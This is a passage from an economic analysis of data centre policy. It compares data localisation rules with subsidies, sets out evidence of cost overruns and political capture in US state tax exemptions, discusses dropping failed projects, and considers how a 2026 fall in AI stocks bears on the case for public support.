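Firms buy less computing at the higher price. Domestic computing still grows if the price gap is small enough that the larger domestic share outweighs the fall in total purchases.

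Suppose domestic computing costs 13% more than foreign computing, as DSIT's figures imply for London compared with Virginia, and a rule requires firms to do 40% of their computing domestically. The average price rises by 5.2%. If demand falls by about twice that percentage, firms buy roughly 10% less computing in total. Domestic computing rises from zero to 36% of the original total, and the rule costs firms about 5% of what they used to spend.

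A subsidy covering the price difference could move the same share of work. It would cost taxpayers 5.2% of the original spending, or 6.8% with λ at 0.3. The law is therefore slightly cheaper in this example, but its cost never appears in a budget, so nobody has to vote for it each year. A subsidy can also be limited to hospitals and power grids, while a general law on personal data affects every online shop.

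Small countries have the most to lose from strict data laws, because a small market can't easily cover the fixed costs of building a data centre. Firms there may face stricter rules and higher prices without any more domestic capacity. Kässi and Lehdonvirta still think such laws may be justified as insurance against dependence on foreign infrastructure. But these laws don't change who controls the operator, the chips or the models, so they offer little protection against a cut-off. A GDPR-level law also lets data move freely between EU members, so it favours Europe as a whole more than any one country in it.

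### Poor information and political capture

Economists have two standard objections to industrial policy, even where a market failure exists. Governments may know too little to choose well, and the companies that benefit may gain control of the policy. The record of American tax breaks supports both objections.

LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025), in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, report that Texas raised its estimate of the cost of its data centre exemption in the 2025 fiscal year from $130 million to $1 billion within 23 months. Both work for Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies, but the estimates are the state's own. These exemptions are close to automatic for any data centre that qualifies, and usually have no cap, so a state learns the cost only after companies have bought their equipment. Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, reports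 that at least 14 states don't disclose how much revenue they lose. In Nevada, companies that comply with their agreements can decide which parts of the audits the public sees.

A subsidy programme can outgrow its purpose. In Washington state, ProPublica reports, a modest tax break for struggling rural areas became one of the state's largest for companies, available even in downtown Seattle. The only audit the state has published found that the tax break cost an average of $53 million a year, and that the companies then using it could meet its job requirement by hiring as few as 260 people in total. State law keeps the actual number of jobs confidential.

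The benefits also go mostly to companies with the means to defend them. Five companies received 82% of the value of Virginia's exemption in 2023, according to The Commonwealth Institute. The state Senate proposed ending the exemption from 2027, which would have raised an estimated $1.9 billion for state and local governments over two years. AJC (2026) reports that Georgia's governor vetoed a suspension in 2024 because it would be abrupt and could undermine investment. The programme is now due to run until the end of 2031. Legislators in at least 28 states have proposed substantial changes to their tax breaks, according to a count cited by Fortune (2026), but CBPP finds that only Maine repealed all its data centre subsidies in this year's sessions.

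#### Dropping losers

Supporters of industrial policy, including Rodrik, reply that governments don't need to pick winners. Any investor backs some failures, and a government can do well if it stops paying for them soon enough.

Suppose a government backs ten projects that each cost 2 to start and 8 to finish. Three succeed and bring benefits of 30 each. Finishing all ten costs 100 and brings 90. If the government stops the seven failures after the first stage, it spends 44 for the same 90. To do this, it must recognise the failures at that point and resist pressure from their owners to continue, but it doesn't need to know in advance which projects will succeed.

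Most data centre exemptions make this difficult because they promise the same treatment for a decade or more. Minnesota has a better arrangement. State law there requires a periodic review of the exemption to end with a clear recommendation to continue, repeal or change it, according to the Legislative Budget Office's *UGA Data Center Evaluation Report*. The review can't force legislators to act, but it makes them decide in public. A fixed budget and an expiry date would do more, since supporters would have to win a vote to keep the programme.

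Data centres typically replace their equipment every three to five years, according to Bloomberg Government, and each replacement gives the government a natural point at which to stop paying a subsidy. A mistaken investment in servers therefore ends sooner than one in a steelworks. Under an open-ended exemption, however, every new generation of chips qualifies again. A $5 billion data centre can spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment, by Hong's account, so at Ohio's tax rate the state would give up more than $57 million a year.

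The exemption is also much less likely to change a decision the second time. By then the operator has a building and a grid connection that took years to get, and will probably buy its next chips for that site anyway. States could limit the exemption to the first set of equipment. Developers would take the later tax into account when choosing a site, but would discount it more heavily than the state does. A dollar saved ten years from now is worth 56 cents today to a company that discounts at 6% a year, and 74 cents to a government that borrows at 3%.

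### When private money becomes scarcer

Private investors invested heavily in data centres for most of the period these studies cover, but shares tied to AI fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. If companies find it harder to raise money, more projects will depend on public support, which could make a subsidy easier to justify.

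Whether it does depends on why investors have become cautious. In the earlier example of a data centre that costs 100 and brings other people 10, a fall in expected revenue from 110 to 95 makes a subsidy worthwhile, but after a fall to 85 nobody should build it. Lower expectations therefore raise p, but they also leave many projects not worth supporting. They may reduce the outside benefits as well, because a country loses less from a cut-off if AI proves less useful.

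Judging by the figures for the 100 MW data centre, a higher p would rarely be enough to justify a subsidy. If p rose from 10% to 50%, the benefit needed to justify a $338 million cash subsidy would fall from $4.4 billion to $0.88 billion, still far above the roughly $155 million that the earlier estimates support.

The case is stronger if lenders stop funding sound projects because of a general panic. A government could then offer loans or guarantees at a price that covers its risk, and stop once private lenders return. But it would have to know that the lenders were wrong about the projects, and the information problem is most severe here. Some applicants would have projects that investors had good reason to refuse. Companies with half-finished sites and falling share prices would also lobby hard for a rescue, so the government would need to set the terms for ending support before it offered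 any.

A downturn makes computing harder to finance, but by weakening demand it should also lower the cost of chips, builders and space in existing data centres. A government that needs a small secure reserve, or computing time for researchers, could get more for the same budget by waiting for those lower prices than by paying developers to keep building through the slump.
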